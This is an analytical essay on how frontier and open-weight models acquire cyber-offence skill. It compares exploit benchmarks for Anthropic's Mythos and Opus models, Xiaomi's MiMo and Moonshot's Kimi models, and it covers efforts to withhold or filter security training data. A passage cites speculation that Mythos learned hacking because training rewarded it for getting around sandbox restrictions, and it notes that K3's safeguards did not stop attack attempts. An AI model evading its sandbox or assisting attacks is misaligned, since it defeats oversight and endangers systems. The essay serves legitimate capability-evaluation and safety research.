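Someone looking for a security flaw would start from the other end, with a record that arrives from outside, and ask what it could change. But both people have to follow the data through the program, guess what goes wrong, and test the guess. In a large project, the length might enter in one file and pass through a dozen functions before the copying happens in another. A coding agent practises following such paths whenever it edits a large codebase.

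Carlini and colleagues' search for unknown flaws worked much like ordinary debugging. They gave the model the project's source code and a machine to run it on, and essentially asked it, in one paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model looked for possible flaws in the code and ran the program to test them, sometimes adding extra output or using a debugger. Another copy of the model then checked whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention. With a different request, a programmer could use the same set-up to look for any kind of bug.

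Persistence is useful in both fields as well. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 scenarios on OpenAI's own cyber ranges, up from 11 for GPT-5.4, and the company attributes the higher pass rate to persistence. Long tasks also magnify small improvements. If an exploit takes 20 steps and the model completes each one with probability q, then

P(whole exploit) = q²⁰

The model succeeds about 1% of the time when q = 0.80 and about 19% when q = 0.92. A moderate improvement in every step would look as if a new skill had suddenly appeared. Real steps are not independent, and a model can retry a failed one, so these invented numbers show only that a general improvement could cause such a jump.

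There is some direct evidence that practice in coding generalises. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes training one of Moonshot's coding models by RL on 1,700 expert-written tasks, then testing it on six outside benchmarks. The researchers read pairs of attempts at tasks that the model could solve only after training. In the attempts from before training, the model had lost track of requirements, tested too narrowly, broken things that used to work, or trusted weak evidence that its answer was correct. Narrow testing and misplaced trust would also spoil a search for security flaws. But the study concerns transfer between programming tasks, which are more alike than programming and exploitation.

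*Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on building specialised cyber models, is more relevant to Anthropic's explanation and supports it less. It compares models that have the same starting point or belong to the same family but differ in their later training. The paper reports that coding-oriented training "does not reliably transfer" to capture-the-flag puzzles. This training made some models substantially worse and others clearly better, depending on whether the data taught the kind of reasoning the puzzles require.

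Exploit development also needs skills that ordinary programming rarely trains. A programmer who finds a crash only has to fix it, while an attacker has to decide whether it can lead to anything useful and then control what it overwrites. OpenAI let GPT-5.5 search browsers and other well-defended software for several days, and it found plausible flaws but never completed a full exploit. OpenAI said the main difficulty was judging which leads to pursue and turning crashes into something the model could control.

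### Millidge's alternative explanation

In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026) suspected that most of the improvement came from direct RL on cyber attack and defence. He called this "highly speculative" and said he had no inside information. He also wrote that, as far as he could tell, Anthropic had never stated where the skill came from. He seems to have missed the sentence about explicit training, which Carlini and colleagues had published four days earlier.

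Millidge's argument starts from how unevenly Mythos Preview's scores rose. Its cyber scores had risen enormously, its programming scores substantially, and most of its other scores less. He expects larger pretraining to bring broad but modest gains. When a model improves sharply in one field, he thinks the usual cause is practice tasks built for that field, as happened earlier with mathematics and coding competitions.

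Cyber security is also well suited to such practice. There is plenty of open-source software to attack, and checking whether an attack worked is much easier than inventing one. Anthropic already had the necessary equipment from training coding agents, and had experience with simulated attacks from its safety tests. Xiaomi says openly that it trains its models to reproduce flaws, and gives similar reasons for choosing that task. However, it found that a language model was inconsistent when used to judge the results.

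Programming skill still matters in this account. RL reinforces successful attempts, so it can't start working until the model occasionally succeeds. Millidge thinks a good coding model already succeeds occasionally at security tasks, and that practice on them can then improve it quickly.

The weakest step is inferring special training in a field from a jump in that field. As the 20-step example shows, a general improvement can also produce a jump on long tasks. Mythos Preview's cyber skill rose alongside its other abilities. Anthropic combined many benchmarks into a general index and found that its models had improved between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the latest period as before, depending on where it divided the two periods. The estimate has wide error bars. Anthropic attributes the identifiable gains to advances by its human researchers, but does not describe those advances publicly.

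OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.3-Codex directly on finding vulnerabilities, so we can use that model for a rough check on Millidge's rule. OpenAI published these scores for it and for the preceding coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex. The last column is the gain in log-odds.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld-Verified) | 38.2% | 64.7% | 1.09 |
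| Working in a command-line terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 64.0% | 77.3% | 0.65 |
| Capture-the-flag security puzzles | 67.4% | 77.6% | 0.52 |
| Paid freelance programming tasks (SWE-Lancer) | 76.0% | 81.4% | 0.32 |
| Changes to real software projects (SWE-Bench Pro) | 56.4% | 56.8% | 0.02 |

The gain on capture-the-flag security puzzles was larger than on the two software-writing tests but smaller than on the computer-use tests. So one model that had received direct security training did not show an unusually large gain in security. But the puzzles may not measure what that training taught, and OpenAI changed many other things at the same time.

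Millidge also predicted that existing open-weight models could probably reach Mythos Preview's level within a year if somebody trained them this way. The larger of Xiaomi's two MiMo-V2.6 models, released about five months later, scored 17.8% on ExploitGym, compared with 17.5% (157 of 898) for Mythos Preview. The test conditions may have differed, and similar scores on one benchmark do not make the models equal overall, but the result fits the prediction well. It supports his explanation of Mythos Preview less strongly, because Xiaomi enlarged its whole RL programme, not only the 4% of tasks that concerned security.

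The LessWrong post *Is Mythos good at cyber because it kept hacking Anthropic's sandboxes?* suggests that the model learned some of its cyber skill incidentally, because training rewarded it for getting around restrictions. Commenters doubted that this taught it much.

Anthropic's account deserves more weight than Millidge's guess, since the company knows which tasks the model practised. But "explicitly" does not rule out incidental practice, and Carlini and colleagues do not say how much security work Mythos Preview did during training. General training probably provided most of the skill and incidental practice probably added some, but outsiders cannot estimate the proportions.

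### Eleven models in order

If general progress drives cyber skill, models that do well on general tests should also do well on cyber tests. The closest published figures are in Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, which covers 17 benchmarks. It uses rank correlation, where 1 means two tests rank the models identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

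These are general benchmarks, and Epoch AI does not appear to have published an equivalent figure comparing cyber scores with general ones. Its cyber index could be used to calculate one, although some of the agreement might result from how the index is constructed. Epoch's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that an index for one field normally reuses benchmarks and difficulty estimates from the general index. The cyber index is a partial exception because it adds security benchmarks from outside the general index.

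A high correlation would in any case be weak evidence that the two kinds of skill are inseparable. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task. A 2026 model beats a 2023 model at both poetry and programming, but that doesn't mean a developer must teach one to get the other. Companies with more money can also afford to give their models more practice in both coding and security.

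The correlation can even stay high after somebody has separated the two. The formula for rank correlation, when there are no ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose ten models come in the same order on a coding test and a cyber test, so that ρ is 1. A developer then releases an eleventh model that is the best of all at coding but only sixth at cyber security. Its ranks differ by 5, and five of the other models now have ranks that differ by 1, so Σd² is 25 + 5 = 30 and ρ is still 0.86. The one model that shows separation is possible hardly affects the average pattern.

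Correlations between cyber skill and general capability describe the models that companies have chosen to build. Finding out whether a company could build an equally capable model with weaker cyber skills requires comparing a model trained without security content to an otherwise identical model trained with it.

### Small models with a lot of security training

Developers of specialised models add security data instead of removing it, which gives another way to measure what the data contributes. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) presents CyberPal 2.0, a series of models with 4 to 20 billion parameters, fine-tuned from general models. These scored 7 to 14% higher on average than models from the same general families. On multiple-choice security questions, the 20-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's o1, and the 8-billion version was competitive with GPT-4o.

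So security data can make up for a good deal of size on tests of knowledge. But matching GPT-4o and o1 on multiple-choice questions doesn't show that a small model can do harder practical work. Both models date from 2024, and AISI reports that no model could complete any of its expert-level tasks before April 2025.

Practical training may improve a small model more than text does. Millidge says that in his team's experience, RL can bring small models to levels that once required more than a trillion parameters, if someone builds the practice tasks and supplies enough worked examples to get the model started. He doesn't give figures or say that these were security tasks.

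Xiaomi's two models have nearly equal scores on CyberGym but are further apart on ExploitGym, which suggests that such training works better for some parts of cyber capability than for others. Practice in reproducing flaws seems to have made up for the difference in model size on that task, but much less on the harder task that follows.

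## April to September 2026: frontier models kept off cyber tasks

Xiaomi raised its models' security skill by having them practise on security tasks. Between April and July 2026, Anthropic instead tried to lower the cyber skill of Claude Opus 4.7 and reportedly gave Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 no deliberate cyber training. All three Opus models are strong at programming, so their scores indicate how much security skill can develop without practice on security tasks.

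### Opus 4.7 and an undisclosed method

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, shortly after it announced Mythos Preview. Bathgate took the title of *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’* from Anthropic's statement. Anthropic did not say in that statement what it had tried, at which stage of training, or whether it had worked. It might have filtered out security text, removed practice tasks, or applied some form of unlearning to the finished model.

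Opus 4.7's cyber scores hardly differed from those of the previous model, Opus 4.6. Zvi Mowshowitz compares them in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the system card. Both models solved 96% of Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles that Anthropic soon stopped using because scores were so close to the maximum. On CyberGym, Opus 4.7 scored 73% and Opus 4.6 scored 74%. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.7 wrote a full exploit in 1.2% of trials and Opus 4.6 in 0.8%, which would be three successes against two in 250 trials.

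Anthropic called Opus 4.7 a "notable improvement" on Opus 4.6 in advanced software engineering. According to gentic.news' *Anthropic Opus 4.7*, it scored 64.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests changes to real software projects, beating OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But it scored lower than GPT-5.4 on AISI's expert-level security tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 48.6% for Opus 4.7 and 52.4% for GPT-5.4, though a gap that small could be chance.

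Better programming with flat cyber scores is what we would expect from a successful differential reduction, but one result doesn't fit. Opus 4.7 made partial progress towards a Firefox exploit much more often than Opus 4.6, which did so in 22.8% of trials. Mowshowitz gives 45.2% for Opus 4.7, while Anthropic later gave 35.2%, perhaps after running the test again.

Another possible explanation for the flat scores is that Opus 4.7 was a modest update and these tests happened to miss the improvement. Only a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the experiment could show which explanation is right, and Anthropic does not appear to have published results for one.

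### No deliberate practice for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5

Anthropic describes the later models differently. It writes that Opus 5, released on 24 July, "is not optimized for cyber capability", and that any cyber skill it shows probably comes from general improvements. It made a similar statement about Sonnet 5, a less capable model. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld cyber training from Opus 5, as it had from Opus 4.8, released in May. The cyber chapter of Opus 4.8's system card doesn't mention this, so the evidence for that model is second-hand.

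These statements describe leaving out practice, a weaker measure than actively reducing a skill. Anthropic hasn't said whether it continued the Opus 4.7 experiment in later models.

Opus 4.8 came out six weeks after Opus 4.7 and did better on most cyber tests. It scored 78.8% on CyberGym, up from 73.1%, and produced 22 full Firefox exploits in 250 trials, up from 3. The exception was Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, in which Opus 4.7 reached the second-highest grade on three targets and Opus 4.8 reached it on none.

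Opus 5 then wrote 131 full Firefox exploits. The count went from 3 to 22 to 131 in fourteen weeks, while Anthropic was trying to reduce exploit-writing skill or at least not training it on purpose. If these accounts are accurate, a model can become fairly good at exploit development without deliberate training in it.

### Three models on four tests

The natural yardstick for Opus 5 is Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest cyber model at the time. Anthropic tested both with safeguards off, so the scores reflect what the models can do rather than what customers may ask of them. The last column shows how far Opus 5 had moved from Opus 4.8 towards Mythos 5:

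share of the distance = (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) / (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8)

| Test and what it counts | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| Firefox 147, at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| ExploitBench, average stages completed out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
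| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox 147, full exploits in 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete control of the program | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

Opus 5 had almost caught up with Mythos 5 at causing crashes. It was further behind at turning flaws into finished exploits, though the size of that gap depends heavily on the test.

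### Finding flaws in OSS-Fuzz projects

OSS-Fuzz is the only one of these tests in which the model has to find a flaw by itself, starting from one of about 830 entry points. Anthropic awards 0.2 for a crash involving a memory error and 0.4 if the model can make the program write outside the memory set aside for the data. An overlong guest name that changes the room number in the hotel's routine is a small example of this. Higher grades require control over where and what the program writes, and 1.0 means the model can decide what the program does next.

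Opus 5 caused at least a crash on 79.4% of the targets and Mythos 5 on 80%. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at identifying vulnerabilities. But the test may not capture a difference between them. Mythos Preview had already reached 76.7% in May, so all three models may have reached the limit of what this set can measure. The remaining fifth of the targets could be very hard or contain nothing more to find.

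The figure also counts a target as a success whether the model finds a trivial crash or a serious flaw. It includes only memory errors, so it is weak evidence about other flaws, such as a booking site showing one guest another guest's bill.

Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 is much harder to dispute. The share of targets with a crash doubled in eight weeks, which a ceiling effect could not have caused. Opus 5 became very good at finding memory errors despite whatever Anthropic withheld.

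The two models had only 17 complete successes between them, split 4 and 13. If they were equally able, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in twenty. By itself, this is weak evidence that Opus 5 is worse at exploit development, but the Firefox results also suggest that it is, and they include far more successes.

### The Firefox 147 calculation

In this test, the model starts with crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147. Anthropic sorted them into 50 categories and ran five trials on each, 250 in all. The model must work out which crashes are useful, choose one, and develop an exploit that reads a secret and copies it to another directory. The test leaves out the browser's outer defences, so a successful exploit would not be enough to take over an ordinary user's browser.

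A trial scores 1.0 for a full exploit and 0.5 if the model controls a register, one of the small stores in which a processor keeps the values it is working on. Opus 4.8 produced 22 full exploits (8.8%), Opus 5 produced 131 (52.4%), and Mythos 5 produced 221 (88.4%). The counts and percentages agree, and the share of the distance is

(131 − 22) / (221 − 22) = 109 / 199 ≈ 55%

In log-odds, the three scores are −2.34, 0.10 and 2.03, which gives a share of 56%, so the choice of scale makes almost no difference. If the trials were independent, sampling error would put the share between about 46% and 63%.

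They are probably not independent. A model may choose the same flaw repeatedly, and nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes in April came from two flaws. Anthropic doesn't say how many different flaws Opus 5 exploited. If it exploited only a few, the difference between 131 and 221 could largely reflect how reliably each model exploits them.

The partial scores show where Opus 5 falls behind. It got at least as far as register control in 218 trials, against 225 for Mythos 5 and 172 for Opus 4.8. Dividing the full exploits by these numbers gives the rate at which each model finished what it had begun:

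| Model | At least register control | Full exploit | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 172 | 22 | 13% |
| Opus 5 | 218 | 131 | 60% |
| Mythos 5 | 225 | 221 | 98% |

Anthropic reads the partial scores as evidence that Opus 5 nearly matches Mythos 5 at "vulnerability finding". That description is loose, because the model receives the crashes at the start. The partial scores measure whether it can pick a promising crash and take the early steps of exploitation. The two models therefore differ mostly in the last part of exploitation, and only the OSS-Fuzz results support the claim about discovery.

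### Exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine and for Linux

ExploitBench gives a more favourable picture of Opus 5. For each of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, the model gets a faulty version of the engine and the patch that fixes it, and has 300 turns to build an exploit. Unlike the Firefox test, ExploitBench leaves important defences in place, including the V8 sandbox, which confines the memory used by a web page's objects so that a flaw there cannot easily affect the rest of the browser.

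According to an Anthropic post that jixiaxue 知识库 (2026) reposted in Chinese, every language model tested could at least reach or trigger the given flaws, but only Claude models from Opus 4.6 onwards made progress on the building blocks of an exploit inside the sandbox. Anthropic's older and newer models therefore differ mainly in the later stages, as they do in the Firefox test.

Anthropic ran five trials per flaw in each of two versions of the test, one of which encourages a model to continue if it stops early. That makes 410 attempts. Mythos 5 produced 132 complete exploits, Opus 5 produced 99, and Opus 5's predecessor, Opus 4.8, produced two.

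Oddly, Opus 5 came closer to Mythos 5 on V8 with its defences on than on the weakened Firefox. Perhaps the patch helps, since it shows the model exactly where the flaw is and the model doesn't have to choose between 50 kinds of crash. Mythos 5 also succeeded in only about a third of its V8 attempts, which limits how far behind Opus 5 could be. In log-odds, Opus 5 trails by about 0.4 on complete V8 exploits and by 1.9 on Firefox, so a single figure for its lag in exploit development would be misleading.

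ExploitGym covers more kinds of software. The version Anthropic used has 869 known flaws: 502 in ordinary programs, 181 in V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. The model must use each flaw to run its own code and read a secret. Anthropic says Opus 5 approaches Mythos 5 when each attempt is limited to two hours, but does not say this about the six-hour limit.

Models sometimes succeed on ExploitGym by exploiting a different flaw from the one they were given, and a judge has to rule these attempts out. Anthropic used the model under test as its own judge. If Opus 5 judges more strictly or more leniently than Mythos 5, part of the difference between their scores comes from the judging.

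### Long operations, and AISI's different verdict

The security company Irregular built CyScenarioBench to test whether a model can carry out a multi-stage operation. Its scenarios come from analysis of real incidents. They include simulated employees, some more careful than others, and monitoring that responds to an attack. Irregular keeps the scenarios private, so a model is unlikely to have read the solutions.

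Opus 5 solved 33.7% of nine challenges on average, against 47.0% for Mythos 5. Each challenge is worth about 11 points, so the difference is little more than one challenge. Sonnet 5 solved only 3.3%, although Anthropic says that neither it nor Opus 5 had targeted cyber training. Opus 5 scored about ten times as high as Sonnet 5, so withholding that training clearly doesn't hold models to one level of cyber skill.

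AISI, however, judged Opus 5 similar to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. It ran early versions of the model on three cyber ranges, with 100 million tokens per attempt. Opus 5 finished "The Last Ones", the 32-step office network, in eight of ten attempts.

A newer range, "Doing Life", resembles "The Last Ones" but has antivirus software on every machine, no outdated protocols, and signed network traffic that an intruder cannot alter unnoticed. No model has finished its 23 steps. Opus 5 reached step 22, one further than either Mythos model, though it completed fewer steps on average. Opus 5 also failed to finish "Cooling Tower", the industrial range, where its average was better than those of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 but worse than Mythos Preview's.

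AISI is the only outside tester among these, so its result deserves particular weight, but it doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's. AISI builds its ranges around weaknesses that are common in real networks, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. To get through a range, a model has to notice these weaknesses, use them in the right order and keep track of a long task. It doesn't have to turn a browser crash into a full exploit, which was the task in the Firefox test, where Mythos 5 had its largest lead.

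AISI judges that Opus 5 can attack a small company's network about as well as the Mythos models can, if the security is weak and the model already has access. Opus 5's weaker exploit development gives such a company little protection. AISI warns that its ranges are small and have no active defenders.

### Whether withheld practice explains the gap

Anthropic does not explain in the system card why Opus 5 is so much closer to Mythos 5 in finding flaws than in exploiting them. A plausible reason is that cyber tasks were withheld from its training, since ordinary coding tasks teach a model to trace faults but rarely to exploit them.

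SecurityWeek writes that Anthropic describes the gap as deliberate. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz also says the model is weaker at cyber offence partly because of the training Anthropic avoided.

This explanation works only if Mythos 5 had practice that Opus 5 lacked. Anthropic doesn't say that in the cyber chapter, and of the earlier Mythos Preview it said the reverse, that it "did not explicitly train" the model for these skills. Mythos Preview therefore makes a revealing comparison:

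| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with at least a crash | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete control of the program | 12 | 4 |
| Firefox 147, full exploits in 250 trials | 177 | 131 |

(The Firefox figure for Mythos Preview comes from a later run than the 181 that Anthropic first reported.)

Opus 5 was slightly better than Mythos Preview at causing crashes and clearly worse at finishing exploits, the same split as with Mythos 5. But Anthropic says that neither Opus 5 nor Mythos Preview had deliberate cyber training. If that is right, withheld practice cannot explain the difference between them. Either Mythos Preview had more incidental practice than Anthropic's wording suggests, as Millidge suspected, or something else about the two models produced the split.

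Xiaomi's two models both had security tasks in their training. They scored almost the same at reproducing flaws, but the large one was three times as successful on ExploitGym. So a gap that appears only in exploit development isn't a reliable sign that a developer left security content out of training.

Exploits may simply magnify small differences between models. If finishing a Firefox exploit took ten more independent steps after register control, the finishing rates of 13%, 60% and 98% would correspond to success rates of 81%, 95% and 99.8% per step. The number of steps is invented, but the example shows that Opus 5 could fall far short of Mythos 5 on whole exploits by being about 5 points worse at each step. Causing a crash takes fewer steps, so the same weakness would reduce the model's success rate less.

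### Mowshowitz's point about size

Mowshowitz suggests why the Mythos models might be better at each step. On Anthropic's general capability index, which combines many tests, Opus 4.7 fell almost exactly on the trend line, while Mythos Preview was above it. He concludes that Mythos Preview was ahead because it could use its greater size, and he treats the gap between the two models as a rough measure of how much the extra size helped. He notes that Anthropic had probably also waited longer before evaluating Mythos Preview than it did with other models.

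If he is right, Opus 5 might have trailed Mythos 5 in exploit development even if Anthropic had given both models the same practice. Anthropic doesn't give Opus 5's size in its description of the model. It charges half as much for Opus 5 as for Fable 5, which shares a system card with Mythos 5. The lower price is consistent with Opus 5 being a smaller model but doesn't prove it.

Size cannot affect every skill equally, because Opus 5 matches Mythos 5 in much other technical work. When Anthropic had the models write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, Opus 5 passed 80.9% of the difficult tests and Mythos 5 passed 85.3%. On a hard task, speeding up the training of a language model, Opus 5 achieved a 14-fold speed-up and Mythos 5 achieved an 8-fold one.

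The earlier formula for differential reduction gives about 1.6 when the compiler task is the coding test and Firefox is the security test. Opus 5 trails Mythos 5 by 1.93 in log-odds on full Firefox exploits and by 0.31 on the compiler tests. The 1.6 does not isolate the effect of withheld practice, because the models also differ in general training and probably in size. If they were otherwise alike, a difference this large would be very encouraging for developers who want to separate the two skills. The result also depends on the security test chosen. On OSS-Fuzz crashes, Opus 5 trails by only 0.04, which would make the difference negative.

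Mowshowitz thinks most tasks don't need the qualities people associate with very large models. Exploit development may be one of the tasks that do, perhaps because a small mistake can make an exploit fail. This would fit both his point about size and Opus 5's good results elsewhere, but it is a guess, and so is the alternative that Mythos 5 had more practice on security tasks. Anthropic could test the two explanations by training a second Opus 5 with cyber tasks and changing nothing else. If that model still finished far fewer exploits than Mythos 5, size or general training would be the better explanation.

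### What Opus 5 may have read

Opus 5 was trained on public web text, an unknown share of it about security, so none of these results comes from a model without security knowledge. The training data runs to May 2026, and developers had fixed the flaws used in the Firefox and V8 tests by then. The data may therefore include public discussion of those flaws, which could have helped Opus 5 on both tests.

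The training data also includes text generated by other models, which Anthropic doesn't name. If any of that text explains how a model found a security flaw, Opus 5 could have learned from worked examples of security research without practising on cyber tasks. Anthropic's statement about deliberate training doesn't rule this out.

So Opus 5 does not test the 2023 proposal to leave security text out of training. It is evidence against the more modest idea that a developer could keep a strong programming model from finding flaws merely by giving it no security tasks. Any security training that Opus 5 received by accident strengthens this point, because a developer would have to find and remove that training too.

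### A few months behind

Mythos Preview set the standard in April, and by late July Opus 5 had matched it on ExploitBench. Opus 5 completed an average of 10.14 of the 16 stages with encouragement and 9.62 without, compared with 9.90 and 9.55 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran five trials per flaw for Opus 5 and three for Mythos Preview. The extra trials probably made little difference, since Opus 4.8's average with encouragement rose only from 5.45 to 5.56 between the two system cards.

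On this test, Anthropic's general model reached the level of its restricted model in under four months, without deliberate cyber training. It had not done so on Firefox or the hardest part of OSS-Fuzz, so any delay from withholding that training was longer for some kinds of exploit than for others.

The restricted models kept improving. In September, Anthropic reported that the new Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests, including ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym.

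## July to December 2026: Moonshot removes cyber data from an open-weight model

Anthropic can still restrict what customers do with Opus 5 because it keeps the weights, but Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its models. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the company released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on 27 July 2026. Cyber data was removed from the training of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, so K3 is the natural baseline for judging what the removal achieved.

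### Kimi K3 against the leading US models

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested K3 shortly before Moonshot released the weights. They compared it with the strongest US models and with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that was the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place.

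| Model | ExploitBench score | Flaws for which the model ran its own code | Average step reached on "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US models, average | 76.2% | 20 of 41 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 0 of 41 | 17 of 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 0 of 41 | 11 of 32 |

All of K3's ExploitBench score came from the stages before a finished exploit. The institutes call their results preliminary, and they could run only a selection of tests because of how K3 was hosted.

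The institutes switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability, but customers get those models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the simulated network. An ordinary user might therefore have got more help with an exploit from K3 than from a far more capable US model. The size of that difference is hard to judge because the institutes did not name the US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

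### The distillation explanation

K3 scored close to Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on popular general benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), so its weakness at exploits looked odd. One proposed explanation is distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot on 22 July of building K3 by distilling Fable 5.

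The Decoder suggests that distillation would explain the gap. Anthropic's safeguard classifiers block advanced offensive requests, so Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming but very little exploit development. A model trained on them would learn to program but not to develop exploits. If this happened, Anthropic's safeguards in effect filtered K3's training data, and K3 would be an accidental test of omitting security content from training.

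The timing makes the accusation less likely. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, says Fable 5 had been public for only a few weeks, too short a time to collect its answers, train a model on them and release it. His objection is weaker if Moonshot is accused of using answers from Claude models in general, because older ones had been available for much longer.

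The Decoder also counts the institutes' results as support, because they revealed exploit skills that the public can hardly access in the US models. But no outside developer has access to those skills, whether or not it distils, so the results don't show whether K3 was distilled or Moonshot trained it entirely by itself.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 strong in areas where the distillation explanation would predict weakness. The model did well on self-contained tasks, including browser exploitation and memory corruption, and was good at adapting public exploit techniques to new conditions. It was also the first open-weight model in Irregular's tests to solve a challenge from CyScenarioBench, on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. On FrontierCyber, which tests vulnerability research on real targets, K3 made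 progress but did not complete any tasks.

Irregular concludes that K3 trails the best closed models more in reliability over long operations than in basic security knowledge. Distillation from a model with cyber safeguards should have produced nearly the opposite result, because the safeguards should not block the long, persistent work that Claude does in ordinary coding sessions.

A comparison with Anthropic's models suggests that K3's result needs no special explanation. Opus 4.8 completed about 35% of ExploitBench's stages on average and produced only two complete exploits. K3's result was similar, at 32% and no complete exploits, assuming that the institutes scored the test as Anthropic did. Opus 4.8 reportedly had no deliberate cyber training, so a lack of practice could explain both results, but so could being a few months behind. AISI had earlier estimated that open models trail closed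 ones by four to seven months.

### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 24 October, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Most of the added training seems to be reinforcement learning, which covers hundreds of fields at once.

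The News International reported that the cyber material Moonshot removed from its mid-training data and RL environments had got there "naturally", so the company apparently did not set out to teach hacking. This is plausible because some ordinary pull requests fix security flaws.

Moonshot says it kept general programming, but press reports of the announcement don't explain how it recognised cyber material, how much it removed, or what it did with borderline cases such as security patches. ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) reports that the company concedes K3.1 Pro can still identify security flaws but says other advanced models are better at this.

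The removal also came late in training. K3.1 Pro starts from K3 and retains what K3 learned about security in pretraining, so Moonshot could control only the data it added. Its experiment tests whether a developer can train a model further without raising its cyber skill as much as usual. The 2023 proposal was more ambitious because it would have excluded the subject from training from the start.

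### A difference of perhaps two problems

Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* identifies the internal test behind Moonshot's comparison as xdev-bench-hard. The filtered model solved 81.0% of the problems and its unfiltered twin 90.5%, so the removals doubled the failures and more than halved the odds of success:

(0.905 / 0.095) / (0.810 / 0.190) = 9.53 / 4.26 ≈ 2.2

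The published scores also hint at how many problems the test contains. On the same test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from another Chinese company, scored 85.7% and GLM-5.3 scored 57.1%, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. All four scores correspond to a whole number of successes out of 21:

| Model | Score | Successes out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removals | 90.5% | 19 |
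| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 81.0% | 17 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |

xdev-bench-hard probably has 21 problems, of which K3.1 Pro solved two fewer than its twin. No smaller number of problems can produce all four scores, and a test with hundreds of problems could produce them only by a remarkable coincidence. With 42 problems the difference would be four, but all four models would have to have solved an even number. These numbers are inferred from rounded scores, so they could be wrong.

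If it is right, the result is very uncertain. Suppose each model tried each problem once and all the problems were equally hard. Two equally able models would then differ by at least two problems in this direction about one time in four. The fall in log-odds is 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.0 to 2.6, so the test is compatible with no effect and with one three times as large.

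Removing practice in vulnerability research probably still affects a model's ability to do it. The best available estimate remains 0.80, but the test is too small to establish it.

### Whether general coding suffered

The 0.80 drop on the security test is a differential reduction only if coding performance fell by less. Checking this requires coding scores for the version without the removals, and the results IT之家 reproduces don't include any.

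K3.1 Pro beats K3 on coding benchmarks. On Kimi Code Bench 3.0 Long-horizon, an internal test of long programming tasks, it scored 61.2%, compared with 55.95% for K3. On DeepSWE, it scored 75.5%. *Kimi K3* reports 67.3% for the older model using the official leaderboard's software, but Moonshot AI may have used different software for the newer one. K3.1 Pro also improved on Agent Arena, a ranking based on how models perform in real users' sessions. These gains show that the additional training worked, but not how much better the model would have become at programming if Moonshot had left the cyber material in.

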